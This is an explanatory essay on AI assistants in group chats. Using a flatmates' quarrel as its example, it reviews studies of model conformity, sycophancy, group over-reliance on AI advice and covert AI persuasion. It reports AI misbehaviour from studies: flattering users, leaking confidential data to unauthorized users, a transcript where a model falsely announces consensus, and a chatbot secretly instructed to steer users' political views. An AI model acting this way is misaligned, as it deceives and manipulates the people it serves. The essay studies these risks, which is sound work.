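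Nearly every model did worse when the requests conflicted. Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out 86% of its instructions correctly when users agreed and 62% when they didn't. Stronger models lost less, with GPT-5.6 Sol falling from 94% to 87% and GLM-5.3 from 94% to 91%. Most of the models the researchers checked followed the stated authority even when it contradicted people's job titles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost about 7 points when the most junior title carried the highest authority, which suggests it partly followed seniority. Flatmates have no ranks, so this task provides little evidence of how a model would choose between Ruth and Owen when nobody has told it whose requests take priority.

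Another task comes closer to comparing the same model with one user and with several, although it tests confidentiality instead of flattery. The model holds confidential information that some users have permission to see and others try to get without permission. The researchers ran the same episodes again with only an unauthorized user speaking. GPT-5.2 leaked information in 32% of episodes when it was alone with that user and in none when legitimate users were also present. Two other models also leaked more when alone with the unauthorized user. Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score, however, fell more over a conversation when legitimate users were present (20 points) than when they were absent (7 points).

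Adding other users also made all four models less helpful to people who did have permission. GPT-5.2 gave them what they asked for almost every time when they were alone with it, but only 60% of the time when others were present. If adding people affects flattery the way it affects secrecy, which nobody has shown, the effect will depend on the model, and some of the apparent reduction in flattery will come from general caution. Unlike in group mode, the simulated users sent their messages through private sessions and got individual replies, so the model saw everyone's requests but not everyone saw its answers.

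Scheduling meetings was the hardest task. Success rose by 15 to 32 points when the researchers replaced the participants with one organiser who answered for all of them, which suggests that keeping track of separate people is a large part of the difficulty. In one transcript, Llama 3 70B proposes Wednesday at 10:30 to a group of six. Four people accept, Oliver asks for a later time, and Rupert says 10:30 is impossible because of system maintenance. The model then announces a consensus, thanks Oliver for being flexible, and assures Rupert that it has found a time that works for him too. This is one failure by an old model, but a similar mistake in a quarrel would be unpleasant, because the assistant would be claiming that everybody agrees when someone has just objected.

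The same researchers suggest that a model without a rule for settling conflicts may also favour "assertive wording" or the roles that speak most often. They offer this as a conjecture and don't measure it.

There is some evidence that an assistant given the right role can do the reverse. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) studied decisions by live human groups and found that AI facilitators addressed a particular member in 68% of their messages, compared with 25% for human facilitators. AI facilitation also increased the number of relevant facts shared by the person who contributed least. An assistant that asks the quiet flatmate what happened that week may be more useful than one that waits to be asked who is right.

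### Three against one

Now two of Ruth's friends join the chat and say that Owen deserved it. The fact that he was away for four days still supports Owen, but he is outnumbered. Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s showed that people often give way to a unanimous group, and models trained on human text might do the same.

The studies of this question share two limits. The "peers" are lines of text that the researchers wrote or generated, sometimes labeled as coming from people, not actual people in a conversation. The studies also use multiple-choice questions with a correct answer, and most quarrels are not about questions of that kind.

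Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, built a benchmark called KAIROS that simulates a quiz contest with other AI agents. A model first answers each question alone. It then sees a made-up history of earlier rounds, in which the other agents agreed with it anywhere from never to always, and finally the same question again with the agents' answers. The researchers measured resistance, the share of originally correct answers that the model keeps, and utility, the share of originally wrong answers that it corrects. The overall change in accuracy is then:

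change = (share wrong at first × utility) − (share correct at first × (1 − resistance))

For example, a model that starts with 60 of 100 answers correct, with a resistance of 70% and a utility of 25%, loses 18 correct answers and gains 10. Song and colleagues tested five small models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families and found that, in general, peer influence made the models lose more correct answers than they gained.

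When the other agents pushed a plausible wrong answer, the largest Qwen model kept 67.5% of its correct answers if the made-up history showed those agents always disagreeing with it, and only 54% if it showed them always agreeing. The study defined trust by past agreement rather than accuracy. If the effect carries over to a group chat, friends who have agreed with the assistant all evening will sway it more easily than Owen, who has been arguing with it.

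Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested whether the identity of the majority affects a model's answer. They showed 12 models with downloadable weights the same wrong answer from seven simulated peers. With no information about the peers, the models switched to the peers' answer in 13.3% of trials. Averaged over three ways of defining the groups, this rose to 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when they belonged to another. Even meaningless labels such as "Group Blue" and "Group Green" had an effect.

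Peers labelled as human were an exception. The models followed them 11.8% of the time, a rate not reliably different from the one with no labels. They followed peers labelled as AI assistants 17.4% of the time. So models don't appear to dismiss a human majority as outsiders, but they don't give it extra weight either.

The results on allies are worse news for Owen. Among people, one person who gives the right answer makes it much easier to resist a wrong majority. Soffer and colleagues added such an ally, and it made no difference when it came from the same group as the majority. The models followed their own group's wrong majority 16.4% of the time with the ally and 16.7% without. An ally from the other group raised the rate to 21.4%. Owen and the three people against him in the flatmates' chat are all human, so his position is closest to that of the same-group ally. But Owen can give reasons,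 which the simulated ally couldn't.

Asking the models to reason step by step before answering cut the basic rate from 13.3% to 6.7% and removed most of the effects of group labels. Many current assistants reason before they answer, so the figures measured without reasoning may overstate how easily these assistants give way.

### How much of this is social

A model that adopts the majority's answer may be responding to the repeated words rather than to the majority. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) tested this by removing the peers and keeping their words. Six small models answered a question, read some inserted text, and answered again. In the main test, the text repeated a wrong answer six times. Hu and Qu chose the wrong answer that each model had considered most likely, and varied only who, if anyone, the text was attributed to.

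| Text the model read before answering again | Correct answers it abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders that suggested no answer | 19.7% |
| The wrong answer from "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on | 57.4% |
| The wrong answer with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The wrong answer from named peers in a chatty tone | 66.8% |
| The wrong answer from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

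Most of the effect appeared even when the answer was not attributed to anyone. Attributing it to numbered people lowered the rate by about 9 points, while attributing it to a panel of professors raised it by about 13. These rates are far higher than those Soffer and colleagues found, but the two studies used different models, prompts and wrong answers, so only the comparisons within each study mean much. Repeating a correct answer without attributing it to anyone fixed 63% of the models' initial mistakes. The models seem to treat an assertion in their input as evidence, whether or not it is true.

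In a smaller test with two of the models, Hu and Qu compared the effect of repeating a wrong answer with the effect of adding speakers. One unattributed assertion of the wrong answer overturned 92% of correct answers, while six copies overturned 75%. With named speakers, the rate rose from 51% for one to 63% for six, still lower than for a single unattributed assertion.

Three people against Owen may sway the model less than their number suggests, because much of the effect comes from Ruth's version being in the chat at all, and it would be there if she were alone with the assistant. By the same reasoning, Owen's own version should pull the model towards the truth once he types it. But he can't count on the model to recognize that Ruth's two friends weren't in the flat that week and are only repeating what she told them, so it may treat one story told three times as three pieces of evidence.

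The models also gave way more often on questions they had been less sure about, abandoning 77% of correct answers when no speaker was named. Who was at fault over the greasy pans is presumably less certain than the answer to a science question, so a one-sided chat may sway the assistant most in a quarrel. It is less clear whether larger models would resist better. Larger Qwen models resisted better than smaller ones in KAIROS, but they were more susceptible in Hu and Qu's test.

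Designers can also have the assistant support the person who is outnumbered. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes a system for groups of four in which someone who disagrees can message the assistant privately. The assistant rewords the objection and posts it to the group among its own counterarguments, so the others can't tell which is which. This could work well for an unpopular opinion about where to go on holiday, but it would help Owen less, because everyone will know who told the assistant as soon as it mentions that somebody was away for four of the seven days.

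## When other people weaken persuasion and when they strengthen it

Suppose the assistant writes in the flatmates' chat that Ruth was right to put the pans on Owen's bed. The message may influence Ruth less because Owen and her two friends are also reading it, or more because two of them agree with it. Social psychologists have collected evidence for both effects since the 1950s, mostly from experiments without any AI.

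### One message, several listeners

In 1981, the psychologist Bibb Latané proposed social impact theory, a general account of how other people affect what someone does. In this theory, the pressure on a person depends on how strong its sources are (their status or ability, for example), how close they are in space or time, and how many of them there are. When several people press on one person, each extra source adds less than the one before. When one source presses on several people who stand together, they divide the pressure between them:

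I = s·N^(−t)

Here, I is the pressure each person feels, s is the pressure on someone who faces the source alone, N is the number of people facing it together, and t sets how quickly the pressure falls as N grows. If t is 0.5, each of four listeners feels half the pressure a single listener would feel, because 4^(−0.5) = 1/√4 = 0.5.

If the theory applies to an assistant's messages, being in a group gives Ruth some protection, even if nobody objects. But each person in a group of four still feels half the pressure they would feel alone, so one message to the group creates twice as much total pressure as one private message, and half as much as four private messages.

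The exponent of 0.5 comes from the other half of the theory, which concerns the number of people exerting pressure. Latané and Wolf (1981), in *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities*, fitted curves to three sets of data on this number. In the first, 154 high-school students heard between one and seven people give a wrong answer, and conformity grew roughly as the square root of the number of people. In the second, 1,008 people on a university campus answered questions about local newspapers by signing under "yes" or "no", beneath the signatures of up to 12 earlier respondents (exponent 0.38). In the third, participants said how much they would like a person, given one-word descriptions from up to 24 of that person's acquaintances (exponent 0.49). None of these curves shows how fast pressure falls as the number of listeners grows.

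For that part of the theory, Latané drew on evidence about restaurant tips, help in emergencies and effort in groups. Rope-pulling experiments by Ringelmann, cited in Latané (1979), allow a rough estimate of t. People pulled with an average force of 63 kg alone and 160 kg in groups of three, or about 53 kg each. That 15% fall implies a t of about 0.15, at which each of four listeners would still feel 81% of the full pressure. Pulling a rope is very different from weighing an argument, and people pulling together also get in each other's way, so this isn't a better estimate for a group chat, but it shows that the fall could be much smaller than half.

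Sedikides and Jackson (1990), in *Social impact theory*, tested the theory on 208 visitors to a zoo. An experimenter, dressed either as a zookeeper or in ordinary clothes, asked them not to lean on a railing. The theory's predictions about the number of targets held up, but its claim that strength, closeness and numbers multiply each other's effects did not. The study also measured whether people obeyed a request, which is quite different from whether they would believe a reply about a quarrel.

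A larger problem with applying the formula to the flatmates is that it covers people who are all targets, and Ruth's friends stop being targets once they side with the assistant. If an assistant counts for as much as a person, which is only an assumption, then the assistant and two friends together put √3, or about 1.7, times as much pressure on Ruth as the assistant would alone. If the friends were undecided listeners instead, she would feel 1/√3, or about 0.58, times as much. The pressure on Ruth is therefore three times as high when her two friends side with the assistant as when they are undecided.

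Latané and Wolf also note that the theory leaves out the message itself, including whether it gives one side of a question or both. Much of an assistant's influence may come from what it says, since it can produce a fluent argument for almost anything in seconds.

### When the others agree with the assistant

The best-known evidence on agreement comes from *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955). Asch seated groups of seven to nine male students in a classroom and asked them to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. All but one student in each group were working with him, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer. People judging the lines without this pressure made mistakes less than 1% of the time. The 123 students who faced a unanimous group gave its wrong answer 36.8% of the time, although about a quarter never gave in.

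Asch also varied how many people contradicted the student. Students erred 3.6% of the time against one person, 13.6% against two, and 31.8% against three. The rate changed little with larger groups, at 37.1% against seven and 31.2% against fifteen.

In a private chat, Ruth hears only the assistant, but if two friends echo it, she faces three voices. When Asch had students judge the lengths of lines, they almost never yielded to one person but yielded to three on nearly a third of the trials. Those students could see the lines for themselves, and a single person has more influence when the question has no visible answer. In a campus survey that Latané and Wolf describe, one earlier signature swayed 20% of the people who would otherwise have signed the other column. The earlier signers were strangers who weren't present, so a few approving reactions under an assistant's message might have a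 similar effect.

The line experiment has replicated fairly well. Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, combined 133 studies from 17 countries that used Asch's task. They found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s, and that conformity tended to be higher in collectivist countries, where people give more weight to the goals of their group. The average error rate in the strict replications was 25%, so Asch's own figure is probably high.

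For their replication, *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) recruited 210 people at the University of Bern and placed each among five confederates. The participants gave the group's wrong answer 33% of the time. When the researchers paid one Swiss franc for each correct answer, the rate fell to 25%.

Franzen and Mader then asked five political questions, which have no correct answer and so are closer to a quarrel than judging the length of lines is. 72% of participants agreed that trade unions should have more power when the confederates said so, compared with 29% when the confederates said the opposite. The average difference across the five questions was 38 percentage points. Many participants may have given little thought to these general questions, and people may hold out longer over something that matters to them.

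The participants in Bern didn't know the confederates, whereas people in a group chat usually know each other. Friendship might make disagreeing feel safer, or it might make it riskier. The evidence is limited but leans towards more conformity among friends. Bond and Smith cite an experiment in Japan by Williams and Sogon that found much more conformity among friends than among strangers. They also cite one by Matsuda that didn't find the expected differences between types of relationship. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* includes a Bosnian replication by Ušto and colleagues in which participants conformed more when the majority belonged to their own group.

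### When one person disagrees

Asch's most hopeful result for group mode is that students followed the majority only a quarter as often when one other person in the room gave the correct answers. (Latané and Wolf give a smaller effect for Asch's work, a fall from 33% to 13%.) Both drops are larger than social impact theory would predict. If pressure grows with the square root of the number of people (an exponent of 0.5) and an ally's pull subtracts from the majority's, one ally against six opponents should reduce the pressure by about 40%.

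In one version, the dissenter chose a line that was even further from the correct length than the majority's choice, and the students' errors still dropped to 9%. A friend who disagrees with the assistant for a bad reason may therefore make it easier for Ruth to admit that she partly regrets what she did. The language models that Soffer and colleagues tested gained nothing from an ally in the majority's own group, so an objection may help the people in a chat even if it doesn't improve the assistant's answers.

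The help ends if the dissenter gives in. Asch had a partner answer correctly for six trials and then join the majority. Students then gave in about as often as those who had never had a partner. When the partner left the room instead, some of his effect remained. If Owen objects and then says "fine, whatever" to keep the peace, Ruth may be about as likely to give in as if he had never objected.

This experiment is a limited guide to flattery because Asch's students could already see the right answer, and the partner mostly made it easier to say it. If someone sincerely believes what the assistant tells them, they need a reason to change their mind, and an ally who merely disagrees with the assistant doesn't give them one.

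### Following for facts and following for approval

In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished informational from normative influence and complained that most earlier researchers had used the term "group" influence carelessly for many different social factors. Informational influence occurs when people treat others as evidence about what is true, and normative influence occurs when they want others to accept them. According to the textbook chapter *Chapter 6. Influencing and Conforming*, informational influence normally leads to a real and lasting change of opinion. People who go along for approval may privately keep their old opinion.

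Asch found both when he interviewed his students. Some of those who yielded had quickly decided "I am wrong, they are right". Others went along even though they suspected that the majority had been fooled by an optical illusion or were copying the first person to answer. The effect of Franzen and Mader's payments also fits the distinction, since a franc gives people a reason to be accurate but doesn't make them better at judging lines. Most of the conformity remained despite the payment, though a franc is a small reward for standing out.

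In the flatmates' chat, Owen's statement that he was away for four of the seven days gives Ruth information that could change her mind even if she were too angry to care what he thinks of her. Her friends weren't there, so their opinion that Owen deserved it gives her very little information beyond the fact that they are on her side. The assistant probably influences her more through its arguments than through her wish to be accepted, unless she has become attached to it. Adding people to the chat therefore adds both another source of facts and social pressure that was largely absent before.

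That pressure can also make a group look more protective than it is. If Owen is reading, Ruth might write that the assistant is being too kind to her and that she overreacted. She might mean it, or she might just want to end the evening without another argument, and a chat transcript shows only her public answer. In Asch's task, researchers distinguish these possibilities by comparing public answers with private ones. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* recommends testing the same people in both settings, because separate groups may differ for other reasons.

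### The chance that somebody objects

All of this helps only if somebody objects. Suppose the assistant makes a mistake in front of Ruth and four other people, and each of the four has a 0.3 chance of noticing it and, having noticed, a 0.5 chance of saying so. Each then has a 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 chance of objecting and a 0.85 chance of staying silent. If they act independently, the chance of at least one objection is:

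1 − 0.85⁴ ≈ 0.48

So a group of five that is fairly observant and fairly outspoken would let the mistake pass about half the time. Adding people would seem to solve the problem, since in a group of twenty, the most that ChatGPT's group chats allowed, the same formula gives a 95% chance that someone points out the mistake.

But friends rarely notice things independently. They tend to read the same news, share the same assumptions and hear the same side of a quarrel. In the extreme case, either all of them notice a mistake or none of them does. Each person's chance of noticing is still 0.3, but now the chance of an objection from four people is:

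0.3 × (1 − 0.5⁴) ≈ 0.28

The figure can no longer exceed 0.3, however many people join, because the whole group has the same blind spot 70% of the time.

People may also be less willing to speak when others could speak instead. Psychologists call this the bystander effect and have found it in emergencies and other situations where one person's action would be enough. If the presence of others lowers each person's chance of speaking from 0.5 to 0.25, the independent group's chance of an objection drops from 48% to about 27%.

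Asch's results allow a rough estimate of how much an objection might reduce yielding. If an objection cuts yielding by three quarters and occurs 48% of the time, yielding falls by about 36% on average. If group members fully share their blind spots, it falls by about 21%. These figures are useful mainly for comparison, because they rely on an effect measured in a line-judging task and assume that objecting to an assistant works like objecting to a majority. They suggest that a group's make-up can matter as much as its size.

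Owen is a stronger example of the same point. He knows he was away and has good reason to mention it, so the probability that he objects to a reply that ignores his absence is close to 1. He is more useful for Ruth's question than four friends who have heard only her account, because those friends are likely to agree with the assistant.

### Groups that lean one way

People who lean the same way tend to lean further that way after discussing the matter, which is called group polarisation. A group that starts out in agreement can therefore push its members further towards a mistake as well as fail to catch it. The two usual explanations are information, because members hear more arguments for the side they already favour, and approval, because each may want to seem at least as committed to that side as the others.

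An assistant that flatters could add to both. In Conlon and Schwardmann's private chats, users seem to have benefited from the minority of considerations that went against their leaning. Members of a group that already agrees might repeat the considerations they like and ignore the rest, which could plausibly turn a mildly useful conversation into a harmful one. This is speculation, because the experiment did not include groups.

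Discussion can also move people away from the opinion they started with. In *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* (Mallinson and Hatemi, 2018), participants gave their view of a local political issue before and after a face-to-face group discussion of 30 to 45 minutes. Franzen and Mader report that 38% of them changed their view, compared with 8% of participants who only read information contradicting theirs. The experiment had 58 participants, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that what other people say about a claim can influence people more than the claim itself. In a group chat, an assistant's message usually comes with other people's comments.

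In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) tested whether agreement from another AI can have a similar effect. In their study, 480 people in Japan chatted about healthy eating with an AI system that tried to persuade them to eat better. A quarter of them did this alone. The rest, split into three groups, were joined by Yuu, a second AI system that played a fellow target of the persuasion. Yuu always began by raising doubts. In two groups it gave in during the third of five exchanges, and in the other it never did. The group whose Yuu never gave in, and one of the two whose Yuu did, had a friendly chat with Yuu before the persuasion began.

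Participants' acceptance jumped in the exchange where Yuu gave in. Among people who had chatted with Yuu beforehand, those who saw it give in changed their attitude by 0.63 points more on a five-point scale than those who saw it hold out.

A persuaded companion made no statistically significant difference compared with having no companion, although the paper's title suggests that one adds to the persuasion. The differences in the paper imply that a persuaded Yuu with a friendly chat moved people about 0.27 points more than the persuader did alone, and that a persuaded Yuu without the chat moved them about 0.16 points less. The only significant difference from having no companion was that people whose Yuu was not persuaded changed by 0.36 points less than people who faced the persuader alone.

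So the experiment is better evidence that a sceptical companion weakens persuasion than that an agreeable one strengthens it. That is encouraging for group mode, with some reservations. People who faced the persuader alone also had no friendly chat with anyone, so they differed from the other participants in two ways. Before they began, all the participants practised judging whether an AI had accepted an argument, which may have made them pay unusual attention to Yuu's change of mind. The experiment measured how people said they would like to eat, not what they ate.

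Each conversation also had only one person, so this was not multi-party deployment. A person who adds several Bots to a chat is in much the same position, and should probably not take agreement among the Bots as independent support. But adding persuaders doesn't always increase persuasion, although social impact theory predicts that it would. Sasaki and Inaba cite an experiment by Fujiwara, Kobayashi and Kitamura in which adding AI persuaders made people feel more alienated and made them less likely to be persuaded.

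### How much persuasion there is to weaken

The value of any protection also depends on how much persuasion happens in ordinary use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured this for one kind of persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot with the usual features of a commercial assistant. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to one of three groups for another eight weeks. The first group used the ordinary chatbot. The second used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The third used the ordinary chatbot and, at the end, had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their mind.

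The single open conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as the 0.034 from eight weeks of covert persuasion. These shifts correspond to roughly 21 and 1 percentage points, respectively, in support for a basic income of $1,500 a month.

Under social impact theory with t = 0.5, a group of four listeners would halve both effects. The effect of covert persuasion would fall from 0.034 to 0.017 standard deviations, which hardly anyone would notice, while the effect of an open conversation would fall from 0.36 to 0.18. Group mode would therefore help people who are already in a persuasive conversation much more than people whose assistant occasionally slips in a remark.

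Covert persuasion was weak partly because it was rare. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in that condition never encountered the subject. After five weeks only a third had encountered it, so the researchers added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics to create more openings. But rarity doesn't fully explain the weak effect, because even among people who received the covert argument because of their assignment, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. Sentences mentioning basic income totaled 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in a typical open one.

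An assistant could have more openings for persuasion in a group, because if it reads a whole channel and posts unprompted, it doesn't have to wait for one particular person to mention money or work. But a group may also be more likely to notice that something is wrong. People who used the covert chatbot rated it slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, by about 0.13 points on a five-point scale, and were less willing to recommend it. In a group, a user with that suspicion could ask whether anyone else had noticed how often the assistant brings up basic income. Velez and colleagues tested only one-to-one use, so neither possibility has direct support.

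Their result is also weak evidence about flattery, because the covert chatbot had to find a chance to argue against what people believed, while a flattering assistant only has to agree with what they have just told it. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats about real quarrels, flattery left people more convinced that they were right than criticism did. Ruth opened the chat to ask about the pans, so she doesn't need a news story or a suggested topic to start that kind of conversation.

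## Whether groups catch an AI system's mistakes

Some questions have answers that people can look up, unlike the question of whether Ruth went too far. Suppose she and Owen decide to move out and ask the assistant in their shared chat how much notice they owe the landlord. It says one month, but their contract requires two, and either of them could check it. Researchers have compared people who get automated advice alone with those who get it with others, so there is more direct evidence on this kind of mistake than on flattery or dependence.

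The opposite of over-reliance is under-reliance, which means rejecting advice that is right.

| | People accept the advice | People reject the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| The advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

A group that simply becomes more suspicious of its assistant will catch more of the assistant's mistakes but also reject more of its good advice. Less over-reliance is therefore clearly good only if under-reliance doesn't rise with it.

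*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that researchers still measure reliance in different ways. Some count every answer that matches the AI's wrong one. Others record people's own answers first and count only switches from a right answer to a wrong one. Counting matches produces much higher rates because it includes people's own mistakes that happen to match the AI's.

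### A second person in the cockpit

In the 1990s, the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking other information. It can cause errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the aid didn't alert them to it, and errors of commission, where they follow the aid's instruction even though other information contradicts it.

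*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes a simulated flight in which students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and several gauges. An automated aid told some of them when to press a button. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always accurate. Those with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also obeyed an average of 3.92 of its six false instructions. They still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for students without the aid.

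In Skitka's next experiment, 48 students flew alone and 96 flew in pairs, with one as pilot and the other as co-pilot. Both had to monitor the instruments, but only the pilot could press the buttons, and the co-pilot also had multiplication problems to do. On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and obeyed 3.25 of the six false instructions. A second person made no significant difference to either number.

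If each person overlooks about 31% of unannounced events (1.85 out of 6), two people watching independently should both overlook only about 10%:

0.31 × 0.31 ≈ 0.10

That would have cut the average from 1.85 missed events to about 0.6, and an experiment with 48 crews of each size should have detected a drop that large. Evidently the pairs weren't watching independently, or the co-pilots didn't speak up. The multiplication problems may explain some of this, but people reading a group chat at work are usually doing something else too.

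Skitka also varied the instructions. Neither telling students that they must verify all the aid's messages nor adding the word "Verify" to each one significantly reduced their errors. But crews who were taught about automation bias obeyed fewer false instructions, 2.59 compared with 3.84 after the usual training. The teaching had no effect on omissions, which is a problem for Ruth because the assistant's worst mistake in her quarrel is to leave out that Owen was away. The published version, *Automation bias and errors* (2000), was an early warning against assuming that two people will check a machine better than one.

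Accountability may matter more than instructions, but the evidence is weaker. In a study of professional pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect on it. However, pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. Careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check, so this doesn't show that feeling more accountable would have helped the others. The study does suggest that a company can't make people vigilant just by announcing that everyone in a channel is responsible for checking the assistant.

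### Groups that agree with the machine

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, found that deciding in a group can make over-reliance on AI worse. They asked 326 online workers to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Participants saw each defendant's age, criminal record and other details, and a yes-or-no prediction from COMPAS, an algorithm that courts in several American states have used. Ninety-three people decided alone, while the other 233 formed 92 groups of two or three and discussed each case in a chatroom until they agreed.

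Groups followed the algorithm in 73% of cases and individuals in 60%. Groups rejected correct predictions less often than individuals did (24% compared with 37%), but they also accepted wrong predictions more often (68% compared with 53%).

For yes-or-no questions, these rates determine how often people end up right:

accuracy = p·(1 − U) + (1 − p)·(1 − O)

Here p is the share of cases in which the AI is right, U is the rate of under-reliance and O is the rate of over-reliance. COMPAS was right about 56.7% of the cases that the researchers drew on, so moving from individuals to groups should have changed accuracy by roughly:

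0.567 × 0.13 − 0.433 × 0.15 ≈ +0.01

The two changes in reliance nearly cancelled out. Groups were right 57.8% of the time and individuals 55.3%, which is not a statistically significant difference. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, groups would have gained about 10 percentage points. If it had been right only 30% of the time, which is conceivable on questions where a model tends to flatter, they would have lost about 7.

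The chat logs suggest how groups came to rely on the algorithm. Some groups began by discussing its prediction, and members cited it to support their own opinions. Groups also used it to settle disagreements. One participant wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." Groups whose members had more varied ways of judging defendants relied on it less, but they were no more accurate.

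Groups did have one clear advantage, which was that their members felt more confident when they rightly overruled the algorithm. They rated their confidence at 4.09 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.81 for individuals. Having someone to agree with may make people surer of themselves when they contradict a machine, just as a single partner helped Asch's students contradict a majority. The added confidence doesn't help Ruth and Owen find the right answer, but it could matter if they have to defend it later.

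Assignment to the two conditions wasn't entirely random, because 22 of the 93 people who worked alone had been assigned to groups that failed to form. Still, the difference in reliance is large, and it counts against the idea that a group will naturally act as a check on the AI.

### Advice from someone who hasn't seen the AI's answer

Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, found the opposite effect with a different kind of input from other people. Their 428 participants judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI model that classified 15 of them correctly. Some also saw another person's answer to each review. The researchers had collected these answers beforehand from people who hadn't seen the model's predictions.

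Second opinions from peers made participants follow the model less, whether it was right or wrong, but accuracy didn't change significantly. The effect was strongest when the peers often disagreed with the model, but it appeared even when they agreed with it about 77% of the time. Participants also took longer to decide, and they felt more confident when they were right.

In another experiment with 516 people, Lu and colleagues told some participants that the second opinions came from a different AI model. The effects were much the same, so the second adviser's answer mattered more than whether participants thought the adviser was human. This is evidence against the idea that another person's presence is enough to protect people from an AI's mistakes. A colleague may help by remembering a relevant fact, such as what a contract says.

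The researchers then let people choose when to see a second opinion. Among participants who asked for at least one, over-reliance fell without a rise in under-reliance, but only when the peers usually agreed with the model. People who ask for help may differ from those who don't, and the researchers found such differences in some comparisons but not others. Still, the result hints that Ruth might do better to ask Owen when she has doubts than to have him comment on every reply.

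Chiang's groups and Lu's participants did different tasks, so no single difference can fully explain their opposite results. The most plausible explanation is that Lu's peers had made up their minds without the AI, while everyone in Chiang's groups saw its prediction before the discussion began. Chiang's groups also had to agree on an answer, which gave them a reason to use the AI as a tiebreaker, whereas Lu's participants could ignore their peers.

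### Chatbots and teams that answer first

These experiments used prediction models that answered yes or no without an explanation. A chatbot can also give reasons for a wrong answer, so its mistakes may be harder to catch.

Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026) studied a setting closer to a group chat in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*. They gave 46 master's students 19 logic puzzles and what looked like a GPT-style chatbot, but they had prepared its replies in advance. The chatbot gave 13 right answers and six wrong ones, each with an explanation. Its first nine answers were all right so that students would come to trust it. Twenty-two students worked alone with the chatbot, and 24 worked with it in six groups of four.

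Everyone first answered each puzzle alone. Some groups then discussed it before seeing the chatbot's answer, and others discussed it afterwards. The groups appeared to rely on the chatbot less than individuals did, and talking to other people improved performance more than the chatbot did. This is encouraging, but six groups is a very small sample, and splitting them between two procedures leaves too few to show which works better in general.

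*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied people with a strong incentive to answer correctly. Nine teams of experienced trivia players competed in tournaments with AI teammates built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On some questions, the human players agreed on an answer among themselves, then saw answers and explanations from two AI systems before choosing the team's answer.

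The teams' own answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers were right 81.7% of the time. They abandoned a correct answer for a wrong AI answer in only 1.7% of the cases where they could have. This rate isn't directly comparable to the 68% over-reliance in Chiang's groups, because Gor and colleagues counted only correct answers that teams gave up, while Chiang and colleagues counted every match with a wrong prediction. The tournament also had no solo players for comparison, so it's unclear how much of the teams' performance came from working together and how much came from their expertise.

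Over-reliance rose above 10% when both AI systems gave the same wrong answer. The teams had even more trouble when one AI repeated their own mistake, failing to adopt the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time. A sycophantic assistant would tend to make this kind of error because it would agree with what the team already believed.

Answering first therefore protects a group only if the assistant doesn't see the answer. If Ruth writes "I'm pretty sure it's one month" in the shared chat and then asks the assistant to confirm it, her guess becomes part of the input, and models often agree with wrong answers that appear there. She and Owen would do better to settle on an answer outside the chat or ask a neutral question. In *Breaking Barriers or Building Dependency?* (2025), students who used a language model in teams for classroom debates sometimes chose to think for themselves first because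 they worried about relying on it too much.

### Several AI advisers instead of several people

Someone who lives alone could try to get the same protection by asking several AI systems. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested this with 348 people, who predicted strangers' incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, and whether people on speed dates would want to meet again. Participants made a prediction, read advice from one or more AI advisers, and then made a final prediction. Every adviser was right 70% of the time.

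If three such advisers made their mistakes independently, a majority of them would be right about 78% of the time:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 ≈ 0.78

With five advisers, the figure would be about 84%. In the experiment, people with three advisers did better than people with one, but people with five did no better than people with three. The advisers were simple decision trees trained on the same data, with explanations written by GPT-4o, so their mistakes probably overlapped. People with more advisers also had more advice to read, which may have made it harder to use.

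Agreement among the advisers encouraged over-reliance, while a single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform. When the advisers disagreed widely, participants became confused and made worse use of the advice. Much of this resembles what Asch found with human groups. But the advisers here were decision trees, so participants had no reason to fear disapproval and probably treated agreement as evidence.

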